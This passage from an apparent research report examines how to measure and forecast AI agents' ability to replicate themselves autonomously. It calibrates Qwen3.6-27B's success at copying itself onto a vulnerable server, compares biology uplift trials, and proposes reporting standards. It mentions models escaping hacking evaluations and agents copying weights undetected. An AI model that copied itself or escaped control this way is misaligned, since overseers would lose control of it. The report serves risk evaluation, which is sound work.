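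The method would need changes to apply to autonomous replication. It starts from how often an attack happens without AI, which for replicating agents is zero, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach works poorly for entirely new attacks. Their formula also fixes the number of attackers for the year, but each successful copy would add another attacker. Errors in the reproduction number would therefore compound, so an estimate that is 20% too high would make the forecast about six times too high after ten generations.

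### A comparison from biology

The best recent example of a test outside the computer comes from biology. Models do very well on written questions about laboratory work, and one outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a benchmark of practical problems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

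| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Experts' forecast for the three core tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The trial did not find that models helped people finish the core tasks, but too few people finished to show that the models were useless. Only nine did, which gave the trial about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

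The forecasts came from specialists and people with good forecasting records, so the result is evidence of how reliable such judgements are. Their forecast of a 12% success rate without models is statistically compatible with what happened, but their forecast of 27% with models is not, since the true rate was probably below 13%. They may still have been right that models roughly double the success rate, which the trial could not rule out. However, many more beginners mastered cell culture than experts had expected.

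A computer-based study with models from the same period had very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without them. The beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. The studies differed in their participants and tasks, so the gap between their results does not isolate the effect of laboratory work, but it is large enough to show that a result on written problems can be a poor guide to physical work.

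Replication tests don't warrant the same discount. Much of the difficulty in the laboratory was manual, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People also used the models badly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than beginners using them. An agent that attacks computers needs no manual skill and doesn't work through a beginner, so its performance could drop much less between the test and the real world.

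The trial's design is more applicable to replication tests than its numerical results. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, recorded forecasts, hid from the assessors which group each sample came from, and measured partial progress, which mattered because so few people finished. They acknowledge that nobody had to set up a laboratory or carry one project through from beginning to end, because they supplied the laboratory and materials and measured the tasks separately. Replication tests share this weakness. The trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

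### A worked calibration

These methods can be combined to estimate, from a published result, how many hosts on the open internet Qwen3.6-27B would have to try for each copy of itself. On the Palisade server, it copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it complied. Published evidence is relevant to some of the five factors in the earlier product.

| Factor | Value | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
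| Host is reachable | 1 | Set by counting only hosts that respond | Leaves out time spent on the rest |
| Host has a usable flaw | 1 in 9,000 to 3% | One Anthropic run; about 90 servers in Unit 42's case | Different agents and targets |
| Host can run the model | Unknown | None | |
| Attempt succeeds | 22–47% | Palisade's 48 runs | One easy flaw and no defences |
| Nobody stops it | 50–100% | Mandiant's median of ten days to detect an intrusion | Leaves out attempts blocked at once |

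The range for usable flaws is the roughest. Its lower end comes from the run in which Anthropic's internal model scanned about 9,000 targets. That figure already accounts for the chance that an attempt fails, so using it here counts some failures twice. The upper end is the statistical limit from Unit 42's case, and the university trial's figure of one in 160 falls between the two. None of the three samples consisted of machines with GPUs.

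For the last factor, at least half of the intrusions in Mandiant's data lasted long enough to finish copying the model, but 50% may overestimate the agent's chances because copying a large model is conspicuous.

Let h be the share of otherwise suitable hosts that can run the model. Multiplying the most favourable values gives 0.03 × 0.47 × 1 × h, or one copy per 71/h hosts. The least favourable values give 1/9,000 × 0.22 × 0.5 × h, or one copy per 82,000/h hosts. The values of h below are invented.

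| Share that can run the model (h) | Hosts per copy, most favourable | Hosts per copy, least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71 | 82,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 710 | 820,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71,000 | 82 million |

The laboratory success rate and the chance of being stopped each contribute a factor of about 2 to the uncertainty, while the share of hosts with a usable flaw contributes a factor of 270. No published value limits the hardware share, so it could contribute more than all of these together, and it dominates unless somebody can estimate it to within a factor of a few hundred. If Palisade ran ten times as many trials, the range for the success rate would shrink from 22–47% to about 29–38%, but the final answer would hardly change. Counting the exposed machines with enough graphics memory would improve the estimate far more.

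Replication also depends on how fast a copy tries hosts. At one responding host per hour, a copy would try 240 in ten days. Even with the most favourable values, it would replace itself only if at least 30% of the flawed hosts could run the model. At one host per minute, the required share falls to 0.5%. Palisade did not measure how quickly its agents could move through unsuitable hosts, so the time spent on each host without a flaw should be among the first things measured.

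### Whether more realistic tests are too dangerous

A fully realistic replication test would require a working replicator, and building one would create the danger the test is meant to measure. The model might escape, as models did from several hacking evaluations in 2026, or somebody might steal or copy the design. Publishing what makes an agent succeed against realistic defences could also help criminals more than it helps evaluators.

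The worked example suggests that researchers can get much of the missing information without such an agent. They can estimate the hardware share by counting machines, and the share of unrepaired flaws from patching records, without attacking anything. A company can test whether its staff would notice a copy by moving a harmless file the size of a model's weights across its own network and then running an ordinary program on a GPU. The laboratory test can stay isolated and measure only the success rate on suitable hosts, so nobody has to combine the parts.

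This answer works only as far as the factors can be separated. GPUs and usable flaws may not occur independently, and Palisade's agents often failed between stages. A few complete runs on an isolated network would show whether multiplying the separately measured factors gives about the right result. That seems a better use of a risky experiment than making the network as lifelike as possible.

Researchers must decide separately what to publish. Hong and colleagues had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks before authorising publication of their trial. Replication researchers could similarly release success rates, densities and defences while withholding the agent's tools and prompts. This would make the results harder for outsiders to reproduce, so an independent evaluator with access to the full set-up might have to check them.

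### What evaluators should report

Reporting standards already exist for related tests. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions two that METR staff contributed to. STREAM sets out what companies should disclose about their evaluations, and so far concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. A standard for replication tests could be short, and the right-hand column applies one to the Qwen3.6-27B result.

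| Item | What to state | Qwen3.6-27B on the Palisade server |
|---|---|---|
| What the test supplied | Target, way in, hardware, tools, and anything the prompt revealed | Server's address, one easy flaw, a GPU and disk space |
| Density of flaws | Vulnerable hosts as a share of all hosts the agent could try | One of one |
| Defences | What could block, detect or respond to the agent | None |
| Denominators | All runs, refusals, and the number that reached each stage | 59 runs, 11 refusals, 28 with full control, 16 copies |
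| Budget | Time, tokens, money and attempts allowed | 30–60 minutes for each replication in the study; limits should be stated too |
| Inference claimed | The setting and success rate to which the result should apply | Copying is possible on a similar unprotected server |

Evaluators can report most of the test conditions without extra work, because they must know them to run the test. Stating what the result implies about the real world is harder, because it commits them to a claim that later evidence could contradict. "The model can replicate autonomously" is too vague for any result to settle, since it could mean one copy on a prepared server or a self-sustaining outbreak. Another laboratory could test a more specific claim, such as that the model will copy itself to between 20% and 50% of unprotected GPU servers with a known flaw.
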